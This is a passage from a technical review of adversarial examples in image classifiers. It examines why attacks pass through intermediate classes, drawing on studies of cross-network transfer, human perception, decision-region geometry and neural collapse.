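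Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, compares the problem to lens flare in photography. A flare can help predict something about a scene, but the camera produces it. Buckner argues that researchers need a similar theory of artefacts for neural networks, to separate real properties that people can't perceive from by-products of the method. By this standard, even if many networks give an image the same label for a third class, that label might be an artefact of how they were all built and trained.

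### Do different networks give the same wrong label?

If a perturbation carries features that many networks learn, those networks should assign the image to the same wrong class. In the digit experiment in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, a linear classifier often made the same mistakes as the deep network under attack. The experiment also included a radial-basis network, which responds to an image according to its distance from stored patterns. The table labels the linear classifier "softmax" and the deep network "maxout".

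| Classifier | Same wrong class, all images that fooled the maxout network (%) | Same wrong class, images that fooled both (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.6 | 84.6 |
| Radial-basis | 16.0 | 54.3 |

The large difference in the first column comes mainly from the radial-basis network making fewer mistakes. Judging from the figures, it misclassified about 29 per cent of these images, compared with about 65 per cent for the softmax classifier.

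Chance explains only part of this agreement. If two networks made errors independently of each other, but distributed them as unevenly as the network Wei and colleagues tested, they would agree about 19 per cent of the time. Both figures in the last column are well above that. But two classifiers may also agree because they confuse the same pairs of digits, whatever the perturbation contains. In Wei's untargeted attack, more than half of the 1s became 8s. Two networks with that tendency would often agree about a damaged 1 even if they responded to different patterns in it.

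Goodfellow and co-authors explain the agreement by suggesting that neural networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. That classifier's weights hardly change when it learns from a different sample, because they reflect general differences between the classes. A perturbation that follows these weights will therefore push different networks in similar directions.

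An idealised example shows what this would mean for third classes. Suppose that each class's weights in a network are the sum of a shared part, which comes from the data, and a random part, which differs between networks and classes. Write the shared parts as u and the random parts on the attacked network as v. The perturbation is the difference between the target's and the source's weights:

r = (u_t − u_s) + (v_t − v_s)

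On the attacked network, both parts of r narrow the gap between the source and target logits. On a second network with different random weights, only the shared part does, because random directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If both parts have the same length, the gap closes half as fast on the second network. The random weights of a third class j are nearly perpendicular to r on both networks, so its logit changes by about u_j·(u_t − u_s) on either one.

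A third class that shares features with the target therefore rises as fast on the second network as on the first, while the target loses half its advantage over the source. The same perturbed images may then pass through a third class on the second network even if they go straight to the target on the first. This could be one reason Ozbulak and colleagues found so many third classes when they gave images from a targeted attack to other networks.

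Evidence on how well target labels transfer is mixed. In Nakkiran's experiments, ordinary attacks produced the same target label on a fresh network 52 to 83 per cent of the time, but both networks had the same architecture and learned from the same ten classes. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a large study in which targeted examples did not transfer between architectures. Transfer also depends on which network is attacked to make the examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that examples made on adversarially trained models fool ordinary networks of other architectures more often than examples made on ordinary networks do.

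Training two models on the same data also doesn't guarantee that the same perturbations will affect both. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a thought experiment in which two models each use a different part of the input, so a perturbation made specifically for one has no effect on the other. The paper also constructs a case in which two models trained on the same data were vulnerable to different small perturbations.

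Someone could easily test whether networks agree on an intermediate class by saving the image from the panda's path that GoogLeNet labels "ostrich" and running it through several newly trained networks. If they ranked "ostrich" higher for this image than for the panda image with other perturbations of the same size, the label would reflect a pattern that networks commonly learn from these photographs.

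### What people see in perturbed images

The evidence would be stronger if perturbations also shifted people's judgements towards the class that the model names, because people learn to recognise objects very differently from image classifiers. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They added a layer to each of ten ImageNet networks that blurred pictures much as the eye does away from the centre of view, then made perturbations that fooled all ten networks at once. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

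Viewers saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing noise, and pressed one of two buttons to name it. The picture was either unchanged, perturbed towards the other class of the pair, or combined with the same kind of perturbation turned upside down. The upside-down version served as a control because it spoils the picture about as much but no longer fits it. Some trials showed an object from neither class, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog", to test whether the perturbation influenced which wrong button people pressed. Pixel values changed by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, or up to 40 in the airplane trials, and people could notice these changes.

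The researchers concluded that the perturbations influenced people's answers. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives an effect size for an experiment with the same pairs of classes and the same number of people. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval) with perturbations towards the other class than with upside-down ones. Cohen's d was 0.66, meaning the averages were about two thirds of a standard deviation apart.

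That result doesn't prove that people saw a trace of the other class. A perturbation that fits the picture may hide the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, and for a viewer who can't recognise the cat, the only other answer is "dog". When people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, they made more errors with the perturbations that fitted the picture (13.5 per cent compared with 8.9 per cent), so hidden details may have contributed to the result.

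Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments with smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 on the same pixel scale, and no time limit. People saw two perturbed versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The table shows how much more often than chance they chose the version the networks favoured. The effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the otherwise unexplained variation that the effect accounts for.

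| The two versions | Named class | People | Choices above chance (percentage points, 95% interval) | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards and away from the true class | True class | 389 | 3–5 | 0.29 |
| Perturbed towards a wrong class, and with that perturbation mirrored | The wrong class | 396 | 5–7 | 0.26 |
| Perturbed towards two different wrong classes | Either wrong class | 389 | 5–7 | 0.25 |

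The last experiment is the most relevant to intermediate classes. For example, people saw two versions of a picture that showed neither a cat nor a truck, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the more cat-like or the more truck-like one. Both versions were perturbed, so general damage to the picture can't easily explain their choices. People must have responded to something specific to the named class, although the effect was small. About 56% of choices agreed with the networks, compared with 50% by chance. People agreed more often with networks that relied more on shape.

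A different approach is to ask people to guess how a machine would label an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments on five collections of images, including patterns with no recognisable object that networks had classified with confidence. People chose the machine's label over other relevant labels more often than chance. But many of these images were artificial patterns or had obvious changes, so people could reason about them in a way that an invisible perturbation doesn't allow.

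*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020) disputes this result. It reports that agreement was weak, varied greatly between people and images, and fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled the choice of images and alternative labels. They attribute much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial properties such as colour. People might likewise guess "ostrich" for a black-and-white pattern without detecting anything that the network used.

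All these experiments gave people a short list of answers, usually only two. Someone who sees a perturbed cat as slightly fox-like can't report it if the only choices are "cat" and "dog". The researchers also used images from completed attacks and asked only about the target classes. To test an intermediate class, they could take the panda at the stage when the network classifies it as an ostrich, pair it with a panda perturbed equally strongly towards an unrelated class, and ask people which looks more like an ostrich. Even if people clearly favoured the first image, the perturbation might contain features of large birds in general rather than of ostriches in particular.

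### When the perturbation becomes visible

Adversarially trained models can make such features visible. During training, an attacker keeps reversing the non-robust features, so using them helps the model little. The model learns to use features that survive small perturbations, and an attacker must then change those features to change its answer. In Ilyas and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, perturbations with a Euclidean norm of 0.5 reduced accuracy from 95.3 per cent to zero for an ordinary network, but only from 90.8 to 70.9 per cent for an adversarially trained one.

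Larger perturbations can change the model's answer, and they often look like the target class. When Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained digit classifier, the attack removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, and erased strokes on the left of an 8 to make a 3. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, did the same with ImageNet photographs, allowing perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 30, about a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. These perturbations changed what people reported seeing, while random perturbations of the same size had no effect.

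The relabelling result depends on the size of the perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations made on an adversarially trained model, again with a norm of only 0.5 and the next class as the target. A new network trained on these images gave the correct class for 5.8 per cent of clean images and the next class for 65.5 per cent. Such small perturbations seldom change an adversarially trained model's answer, so they contained too little of the target class's features for the new network to learn from.

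Adversarially trained models could help separate the possible causes of an intermediate class. If a model labels the panda "ostrich" only because of non-robust features, that label should usually disappear from the path when the attack is on an adversarially trained model. If the cause is a visible likeness between the animals, the label should remain, and people should be able to see the panda become somewhat ostrich-like before it looks like a vulture. Digits would make a simpler test. An attack from 8 to 7 might first erase the strokes on the left and then the lower curve. After the first step, the image would visibly be a 3, so the label "3" would describe it fairly.

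No study, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have recorded which classes adversarially trained models predict along such paths. Published pictures show the start and end of attacks, and sometimes intermediate stages, but without a tally of the labels. A comparison with ordinary networks would need to use images on which both models initially give the source class a similar lead in logits. Otherwise, if adversarial training reduces that lead, third classes could appear more often for that reason alone.

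## What do the regions that a path crosses look like?

Each label on a path corresponds to a decision region. If the label changes from "panda" to "ostrich" to "vulture" along an unbroken path, the ostrich region borders the panda region in one place and the vulture region in another. We can conclude that the ostrich region lies between the other two, as Belgium lies between France and the Netherlands, only if few regions border one another and their shapes are fairly simple.

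### Borders in many dimensions

The boundary between classes i and j consists of the inputs x where zᵢ(x) = zⱼ(x) and no other logit is higher. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, this boundary is a surface with 150,527 dimensions.

If each of 1,000 classes had one connected region on a plane, at most 3 × 1,000 − 6 = 2,994 of the 499,500 pairs of classes could share a border, so it would be notable for two classes to share one. In three or more dimensions, every region can border every other.

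Even in a linear classifier, every pair of classes can easily share a border. Suppose the weight vectors of its 1,000 classes are linearly independent, which is easy to satisfy in 150,528 dimensions. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, any list of 1,000 logits can then be produced by some input, including a list in which "ostrich" and "fire engine" tie for first place. The same holds for any other two classes, so all 499,500 pairs share a border. The pairs differ only in how far their borders are from a particular photograph.

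The regions of a linear classifier are convex, which means that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. A neural network's regions don't have to be convex, so researchers have studied their shape experimentally.

### Joining two pictures of the same class

The images a network labels "puma" could form one connected region or many separate pockets. In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took pairs of images that CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, labeled the same and looked for a path between them that stayed inside that label's region. They first tried a straight line. If it left the region, they took its midpoint, added the smallest perturbation that restored the label, and repeated the procedure between that new point and each of the two images.

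They tested 1,000 pairs of images in each of three situations. In the first, both images were ordinary photographs. In the second, one was a photograph of something else, perturbed to get the same label. In the third, one was perturbed random noise. The method found a path every time, with about ten intermediate points on average. Other networks gave similar results.

The paths were about 0.01 per cent longer than straight lines. A single bend halfway along such a path would move its midpoint sideways by only 0.7 per cent of the distance between the two images. Yet such small shifts can change which classes a path crosses. In one illustration, the straight line between two photographs with the same label crossed four other regions, while the slightly bent path avoided all of them.

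The researchers checked the labels at very closely spaced points, which is strong evidence but not proof that the whole path stays inside the region. The method also uses adversarial perturbations to bring stray points back into the region. A small perturbation can give almost any picture almost any label, so it isn't surprising that the method can join a picture of a puma to perturbed noise. The pictures in a connected region therefore don't have to resemble one another.

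Fawzi and colleagues also blended images from the same region in random proportions. On three ImageNet networks, blends of two images kept the region's label about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers didn't report which labels the other fifth received. The share that kept the label fell steeply as they added more images, so the regions are connected but not convex.

In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) drew a line between every two correctly classified images of ships in the CIFAR-10 test set. They found that 89 per cent of the lines stayed entirely inside the "ship" region. Such lines connected each image to at least 220 others, and a chain of them could join any two images.

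Their network had only two classes, ships and planes, so a line that left the "ship" region could only enter the "plane" region. With 1,000 classes, it could enter many more regions. The network also received 200 numbers summarising each picture instead of the full picture, and it classified 84 per cent of the test images correctly. The 89 per cent therefore comes from a much simpler problem than the panda's path.

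### Can a connected region have holes?

A connected region can still have a hole, as a ring does, and a loop around that hole can't shrink to a point without leaving the region. Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether decision regions have holes of this kind in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026). They took four images with the same label, joined them into a loop with the path-finding method of Fawzi and colleagues, and tried to stretch a surface across the loop without leaving the region.

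The surface starts as a simple blend of the four images. A program divides it into patches, checks the labels and moves any points outside the region back into it. It keeps dividing a patch until all the labels it checks are correct, or until the patch is so small that its corners differ by no more than half a grey level. One grey level is the difference made by changing every colour value by one step out of 255.

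The researchers tested 1,000 loops, one for each ImageNet label, on each of six networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-Tiny, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T), and the program filled all 6,000. The first simple surface was good enough for 6.5 to 41.5 per cent of the loops, depending on the network. On CIFAR-100, the program filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for networks with random weights. The researchers had to adjust the random networks' logits because otherwise each one gave nearly every image the same label. This comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of training.

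To check that the program could fail, the researchers gave it an artificial region with a known hole. It could not fill the loop when the hole's radius was half a grey level or more, but it missed holes with a radius of a quarter of a grey level or less. The program also checks labels only at separate points, and when the researchers checked two finished surfaces more closely, 6 of 8,450 points had the wrong label.

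The test would also miss some structures that matter for intermediate classes, such as a pocket of "ostrich" enclosed in the "panda" region. The pocket is like a closed bubble in a block of cheese. A loop of string around the bubble could slip past it and shrink to a point, but a loop around a tunnel from one side of the block to the other could not. The program could therefore fill every loop in the "panda" region even though a path could still run into the pocket.

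The one sign of such a pocket is a small hole in VGG-16's region for the correct class, which Liu and colleagues found when they mapped the labels on a plane through a photograph of an anemone fish. The four other networks had no such hole on the same plane. A flat slice can't show whether the hole is an enclosed pocket or part of a larger region that reaches the plane from outside.

### Boundaries curve in only a few directions

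A path is more likely to leave a region and return to it where the boundary bends sharply. Write F for the difference between two logits, zᵢ − zⱼ, so that F = 0 on the boundary. At a boundary point, the curvature along a direction v is

κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F. A curvature of 0 means that the boundary is flat in that direction, and a curvature of 0.1 means that it bends like a circle of radius 10.

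Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks, LeNet and NiN. At the point nearest to each image, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. Many of the curved directions were the same from image to image. When the researchers found the most curved directions near 100 training images, the boundary also curved strongly in those directions near other images.

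*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), an earlier version of the study, compared the 200 most curved shared directions with different kinds of change to an image. The table gives the part of each change that lies within these directions, as a fraction of the change's total length.

| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
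| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The value for random noise matches chance, since √(200/3,072) is about 0.26. Adversarial perturbations lie along the curved directions far more than chance would predict, and the difference between two images lies along them far less. An interpolation from a panda to a vulture therefore moves mostly in directions where the boundaries are flat, while an attack moves largely in directions where they curve. This is another reason, besides the visible double exposure, why interpolations may be a poor guide to the intermediate classes on adversarial paths.

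### Directions that raise the same class for nearly every image

Some of the curved directions are linked to particular classes. To look for these directions, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, moved many images to their nearest boundary with a chosen class, averaged the second derivatives there, and picked the directions in which the boundary curved most.

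For NiN on CIFAR-10, researchers found a pattern of faint diamond-shaped stripes that raised the "frog" logit of nearly every image. Adding enough of it made the network label a deer, and other pictures, as "frog". Moving any frog image far enough along another direction gave it a different label. There were similar directions for all the other classes. Directions in which the decision boundary was flat had almost no effect on the label. People could see no clear connection between the patterns and their classes.

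When Jetley and colleagues plotted the frog logit against the strength of the pattern, the curves for different images had nearly the same shape, but some were higher than others. The logit was therefore roughly a sum of two parts:

z_frog(x) ≈ G(amount of the pattern in x) + H(everything else in x)

If "ostrich" has such a direction and perturbations towards "vulture" have a component along it, the ostrich logit would rise by a similar amount for almost any source image.

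The curves were also roughly symmetrical, so subtracting the stripes often raised the frog logit just as adding them did. If the logit were a straight line, reversing the perturbation would lower it instead. The slope is zero at the lowest point of a symmetrical curve, so for an image near that point, the gradient would be close to zero even if the frog logit was about to rise. A forecast that treats each logit as a straight line could therefore miss the third class altogether.

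### Regions that reach pictures of other classes

A region can also extend a very long way from the photographs that belong in it. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023), changed a picture of a goose until it looked like a Scottish terrier while the network continued to label it "goose" with high confidence. If an ordinary attack follows the gradient to change the label, this method moves at right angles to the gradient to keep it:

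1. Compute the difference Δ between the target picture and the current image.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss for the source class, here "goose".
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ − g(g·Δ)/‖g‖².
4. Move a fraction of the way in the remaining direction.
5. Take a small step that lowers the loss, to make up for any confidence lost, and return to the first step.

The method works because only one of the 150,528 dimensions lies along the gradient. To a first approximation, movement in all the others leaves the confidence unchanged.

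Balasubramanian and colleagues applied the method to about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five target pictures from other classes for each. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images differed from the target pictures by only about two grey levels per colour value. Confidence in the source class stayed high along the straight line from the source photograph to each final image. They therefore describe this high-confidence region as star-like, with long arms reaching from the source photograph towards pictures of other classes.

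To see what lies between the arms, they measured confidence inside triangles whose corners were the source photograph and two of the final images. DeiT-S in the table is a vision transformer.

| Network | Confidence at the source | Average along the arms | Average inside the triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
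| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The ordinary ResNet-50's confidence is much lower between the arms than along them. The researchers didn't record which classes the network predicted between the arms. The adversarially trained ResNet-50's confidence stays high over much more of the triangle, so its region has fewer or shallower gaps in these slices.

If the "goose" region contains a near-copy of almost any photograph, and other classes have similar regions, then many regions must lie close together around almost every photograph. So a border between two regions is not evidence that the network represents their classes as similar.

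Balasubramanian and colleagues also used ordinary targeted attacks to perturb a picture until ResNet-50 gave it the class of a second picture, then blended the result with that second picture. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence in the shared class was high at both ends of the blend but fell to nearly zero in between. One likely reason is that blending weakens the perturbation while the first picture is still clearly present.

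This is consistent with the nearly straight paths that Fawzi and colleagues found between perturbed images and photographs, since small bends kept those paths inside the region. It also suggests that an attack on a panda enters a different part of the "vulture" region from the one that contains photographs of vultures. The classes that border that part may have little to do with the classes that the network confuses with real vultures.

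### A line through classes chosen in advance

The sequence of labels along a path can mean very little. The most direct example is Fort's straight path from an airplane through classes 111, 222, 333, 444 and 555, which in ImageNet's standard numbering are nematode, kuvasz (a white sheepdog), hamster, tandem bicycle and fire engine.

To find the perturbation P, Fort treated its five strengths as five separate images and minimised their average loss, where X is the airplane picture:

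L(P) = −(1/5) × [log p₁₁₁(X + P) + log p₂₂₂(X + 2P) + … + log p₅₅₅(X + 5P)]

At each step, the Adam optimiser changed P in a direction that lowered this average. Nothing else in the method favoured one sequence of classes over another.

The conditions were very different from those of the ostrich picture, where the perturbations were invisible. The airplane came from CIFAR-10 and had only 32 × 32 pixels, so P had to be large. Fort expected the perturbation to be much less noticeable at 224 × 224 pixels. ResNet-50 had also misclassified the original picture as a three-toed sloth (class 364).

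If the logits had changed linearly along the path, the classes could not have been put in any order. Each new top class must rise faster than the one before, so it would have had to start with a lower logit. Five classes chosen without regard to their logits would be in the right order only once in 120 times, and the ten classes on Fort's line from the container ship about once in 3.6 million. That line almost certainly depended on bends in the logits.

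The bends are even clearer in two dimensions. Fort optimised two perturbations together to control the labels at 288 points on a plane through an airplane picture. On the map of that plane, the regions classified as "laptop" spell "AGI" and those classified as "turtle" form the outline of a tortoise, on a background of "daisy". If the logits changed linearly across the plane, each class would fill a single convex area, so none could form a letter G.

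An attacker can therefore build a path through unrelated classes in whatever order they choose. A path from "panda" to "ostrich" to "vulture" is not by itself enough to conclude that the network represents the three as related.

### How many regions surround an image?

Fort also estimated the number of regions around a single image, using perturbations that change the labels of many images at once. For example, one perturbation could turn a cat into a "tree" and a tortoise into a "plane". For images of 224 × 224 pixels, Fort could use one perturbation to give chosen labels to about 160 images.

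The estimate starts from a simple model. Suppose that each image has N regions around it, each with one of C classes at random. A random perturbation gives one image its chosen label with probability 1/C, and gives n images their chosen labels with probability (1/C)ⁿ. To find a perturbation that works for all of them, we need about N·(1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1. The largest possible number of images is therefore

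n_max ≈ log N / log C

and, turned round, N ≈ C^n_max. With 100 images and 1,000 classes, this gives 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰ regions. With ten classes it gives 10¹⁰⁰. Fort writes the result as 10^O(100), meaning that the exponent is of the order of a hundred, and calls the model a toy theory.

The weakest step is the assumption that each region provides only one attempt. In a simple example with two images and ten classes, the possible perturbations are points on a square. The first image's label depends only on the horizontal position, in ten vertical strips, and the second image's label depends only on the vertical position, in ten horizontal strips. All 100 pairs of labels appear somewhere on the square. The formula therefore predicts 100 regions around each image, but each has only ten. The larger figure is the number of combinations of labels across images, which can far exceed the number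 of regions around any one image.

The same problem arises in the full pixel space. Suppose the logits are linear around each image, so that each image has only 1,000 regions, one per class. To give an image any chosen label, an attacker needs to control 999 differences between logits. If the gradients are independent, 150,528 pixel values are enough to control the labels of 150,528 / 999, or about 150, images. That is close to the number Fort reached, and it doesn't require 10³⁰⁰ regions. This linear model is unrealistic for ResNet-50, because it predicts that the number of images grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas Fort found much slower growth, roughly with the logarithm of the picture's width. But it shows that the success of these attacks can't by itself establish how many regions there are.

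The model also assumes, probably wrongly, that all classes are equally common and that different images respond independently to the same perturbation. Universal perturbations tend to push most images into a few dominant classes, and the directions that Jetley and colleagues found raise the score of the same class for nearly every image.

Even if the estimate were right, it would not conflict with the evidence that each class has one connected region. Fort's regions are areas of high confidence near an image, and several of them could join farther away, as the fingers of a hand do at the palm. A path could then cross the same connected "ostrich" region several times.

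### Why the order on an ordinary path may still be informative

Fort used an optimiser to search for these paths. An ordinary targeted attack raises the target's probability, and its loss has no term that rewards reaching "ostrich" first. If a third class appears anyway, the reason must lie in the image, the network and the details of the attack. We can therefore learn something from these unplanned sequences that we can't learn from constructed ones.

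Ordinary directions also seem to cross far fewer classes. Liu and colleagues mapped a plane containing VGG-16's gradient at the anemone fish image and a random direction at right angles to it. Of 1,000 possible labels, only 9 appeared on the plane for ResNet-50, 10 for VGG-16 and ResNet-152, and 21 for GoogLeNet and ResNet-101. The researchers suggest that this partly explains why one-step attacks so rarely reach a chosen target.

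Along the gradient, all three ResNets gave "orange" as their first wrong label, although the gradient came from a different network. Farther from the photograph, their labels differed. This was only one image, and an anemone fish is often orange, but the result suggests that the first class on a path may depend on something the networks share, while later ones depend more on the individual network. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* reports that, in a given direction, the boundaries of two models are usually closer to each other than to the original image, which may explain this.

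If a network is nearly linear around an image, we can even estimate which boundary is closest. The distance from an image of class s to the boundary with class k is then

distance = (z_s − z_k) / ‖g_k − g_s‖

If a class's logit trails by 2 points and the gradient difference has length 1, the class's boundary is at a distance of 2. If another class trails by 6 points but its gradient difference has length 6, its boundary is at a distance of 1, so it is easier to reach despite its lower logit.

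In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) used this formula to choose targets. They calculated the distance for the 100 classes with the highest logits and attacked the nearest nine. They compared this method with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks whose targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On nine networks trained on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, the new method succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, and on a few more. In two of the extra cases, the successful targets had the 18th and 52nd highest logits.

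The improvement was at most 0.07 percentage points, so the starting logits alone were nearly always enough to find a successful target for a vulnerable image. Still, when Melamed and colleagues ranked classes by estimated distance, successful targets were more concentrated at the top of the list. They also plotted the logits along the paths to several adversarial images and found that straight lines drawn from the clean image matched them closely.

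However, they chose networks built to resist attacks, and ordinary networks may be less linear. In the two-class network that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary studied, a similar linear estimate underestimated the distance to the nearest boundary by a factor of about two for images very near it, and by a factor of 20 or more for some images farther away. A forecast of the first label change is therefore more reliable than one of the third or fourth.

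The order of labels on an ordinary path also depends on choices such as the step size, the loss and the starting point. An experimenter could vary these while keeping the image and target fixed. If "ostrich" still appeared between "panda" and "vulture" on most paths, and on other networks too, an accidental corner of one region would be an unlikely explanation. The experimenter could then check whether the three classes also lie close together in the network's last layer.

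## What does the arrangement of classes inside the network predict?

If h is the list of numbers that represents an image in the network's last layer, the logit of class k is

z_k = w_k·h + b_k

where w_k is a list of weights for that class and b_k is a constant. The class mean is the average representation of a class's images. If the mean of "ostrich" lay between those of "panda" and "vulture", we might expect a path from one to the other to pass through "ostrich". But in a space with hundreds of dimensions, there may be nothing between two classes. Two idealised arrangements give opposite predictions.

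### Classes at equal angles

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training networks long after they classified almost every training image correctly. They used three types of network and seven collections of images, including ImageNet. Four changes happened together, which they call neural collapse:

1. The representations of each class's training images drew together around the class mean.
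2. The class means settled at the same distance from their overall average, with the same angle between every pair.
3. The weights w_k came to point in the same directions as the class means.
4. The network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest.

The angle depends only on the number of classes, K. Subtract the overall average from each class mean and scale the results to length 1, which gives m₁, …, m_K. These vectors add up to zero. The inner product of m₁ with the whole sum is therefore also zero, and it consists of 1 (from m₁ itself) and K − 1 equal terms. Each of those terms must be

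m_i·m_j = −1/(K − 1)

Three classes form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. The angle between any two classes, measured from the center, is about 96 degrees with ten classes and almost exactly 90 degrees with 1,000.

Now move the representation in a straight line from the source's mean to the target's, so that h = (1 − λ)·m_s + λ·m_t. Apart from a common scale, the logits are

- source: 1 − λK/(K − 1)
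- target: −1/(K − 1) + λK/(K − 1)
- every other class: −1/(K − 1)

The target's score starts level with those of all the other classes except the source, then rises while theirs stay constant, so none of them ever leads. With ten classes, the source and target tie at 0.44 halfway, when the others are still at −0.11.

The same result holds for any straight line from the source's mean. All the other classes start with equal scores, so the one whose score rises fastest overtakes the source first and stays highest. If an attack on a perfectly collapsed network passes through a third class, then the image did not start at its class mean or its representation did not move in a straight line.

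Neural collapse describes training images, and new images are more scattered around their class means. The ImageNet networks that Papyan and colleagues trained classified only 50 to 64 per cent of test images correctly, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that collapse fails on test images even for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. When an image lies off its class mean, the other classes no longer start with equal scores, and one of them may start high enough to have the top score for part of the path to the target class.

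A straight path in pixel space also becomes a curve in the last layer, and even its first step may not point straight at the target. Near the clean image, a small pixel change r moves the representation by J·r, where J is a table of derivatives. The pixel change that best closes the gap between source and target is Jᵀ(w_t − w_s), which moves the representation by JJᵀ(w_t − w_s). This movement points straight at the target only if pixel changes can move the representation equally easily in all the directions that matter. Otherwise it tilts, and the tilt can favour a third class even though the means of the source, the target and the third class form an equilateral triangle. If the movement stays in the plane of that triangle but tilts more than 30 degrees towards the third class, the third class takes the lead, and the target can overtake it only if the attack later changes direction.

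A path from one mean to the other would have to move far from the straight line between them to reach a third class. The deviation needed is smallest at the halfway point, where it is still 29 per cent of the distance between the means.

Papyan and colleagues point out that under perfect symmetry, no two classes would be easier to confuse than any other two. But in the transfer experiments by Ozbulak and colleagues, networks usually classified perturbed images of dogs as other kinds of dog, and perturbed images of birds as other kinds of bird. Those ImageNet networks were clearly far from symmetrical on the images tested.

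### Where attacked images end up

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how attacks affect a collapsed network. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 for 400 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then attacked the training images with ten steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. After the attack, the images of each true class no longer formed any regular pattern, whereas random noise with a standard deviation of 8 barely disturbed the arrangement.

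When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the label the network now gave them, the average direction of each group was close to the mean of that wrong class. The deviation was small compared with the 96 degrees between classes. They also ran targeted attacks that moved images from each class to the next one in the list. All of these attacks succeeded, and the groups again ended near the directions of their targets, although they were more scattered than clean images and lay at varying distances from the centre. They describe the representations as "leaping" from one class mean to another.

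We would expect this result if no attack passed through a third class, but it doesn't show that none did. The researchers measured only where each attack ended, so they would have missed one that briefly passed through "frog" on its way from "cat" to "dog". They also averaged over whole groups, which would hide a minority of stray images.

Much of the change happened late in the network. When Su and colleagues classified attacked images by the nearest class mean in an early layer, about 40 per cent still came out as their true class. An adversarially trained network kept its equal angles under attack, but TRADES, another robust training method, produced robustness without collapse. Equal angles therefore neither guarantee robustness nor are necessary for it.

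### More classes than room

Placing K classes at equal angles to one another takes K − 1 dimensions, so 1,000 classes need 999. ResNet-18's last layer has only 512, too few to arrange them this way. GoogLeNet, which labeled the panda an ostrich, has 1,024, so a shortage of dimensions did not force its classes closer together.

Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, worked out how classes are arranged when there are too many for all the angles between them to be equal. They studied networks that scale all representations and weights to length 1, and found that training pushes each class as far as possible from the rest. In two dimensions, the classes spread evenly around a circle. In d dimensions, if there are more than d + 1 classes but no more than 2d, an ideal solution puts every pair of classes at right angles, except for some pairs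 that point in exactly opposite directions.

A thousand classes in 512 dimensions fall within that range. On a straight line between two classes at right angles, the source's logit is 1 − λ, the target's is λ, and no other class rises above 0, so again no third class leads. Ordinary ResNet-18 training doesn't fix the lengths, so its arrangement will differ. Still, having a few hundred fewer dimensions than classes is not enough to create intermediate classes.

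Severe crowding does create intermediate classes. In a simple example, seven classes are spaced evenly around a circle, each with a weight vector that points to its own position, and a straight path runs from class 1 to class 4. The table shows the logits of the four classes on that side of the circle; the other three never have the highest logit.

| Part of the way | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Prediction |
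|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 1 |
| 36% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.22 | 1 and 2 tie |
| 43% | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2 and 3 tie |
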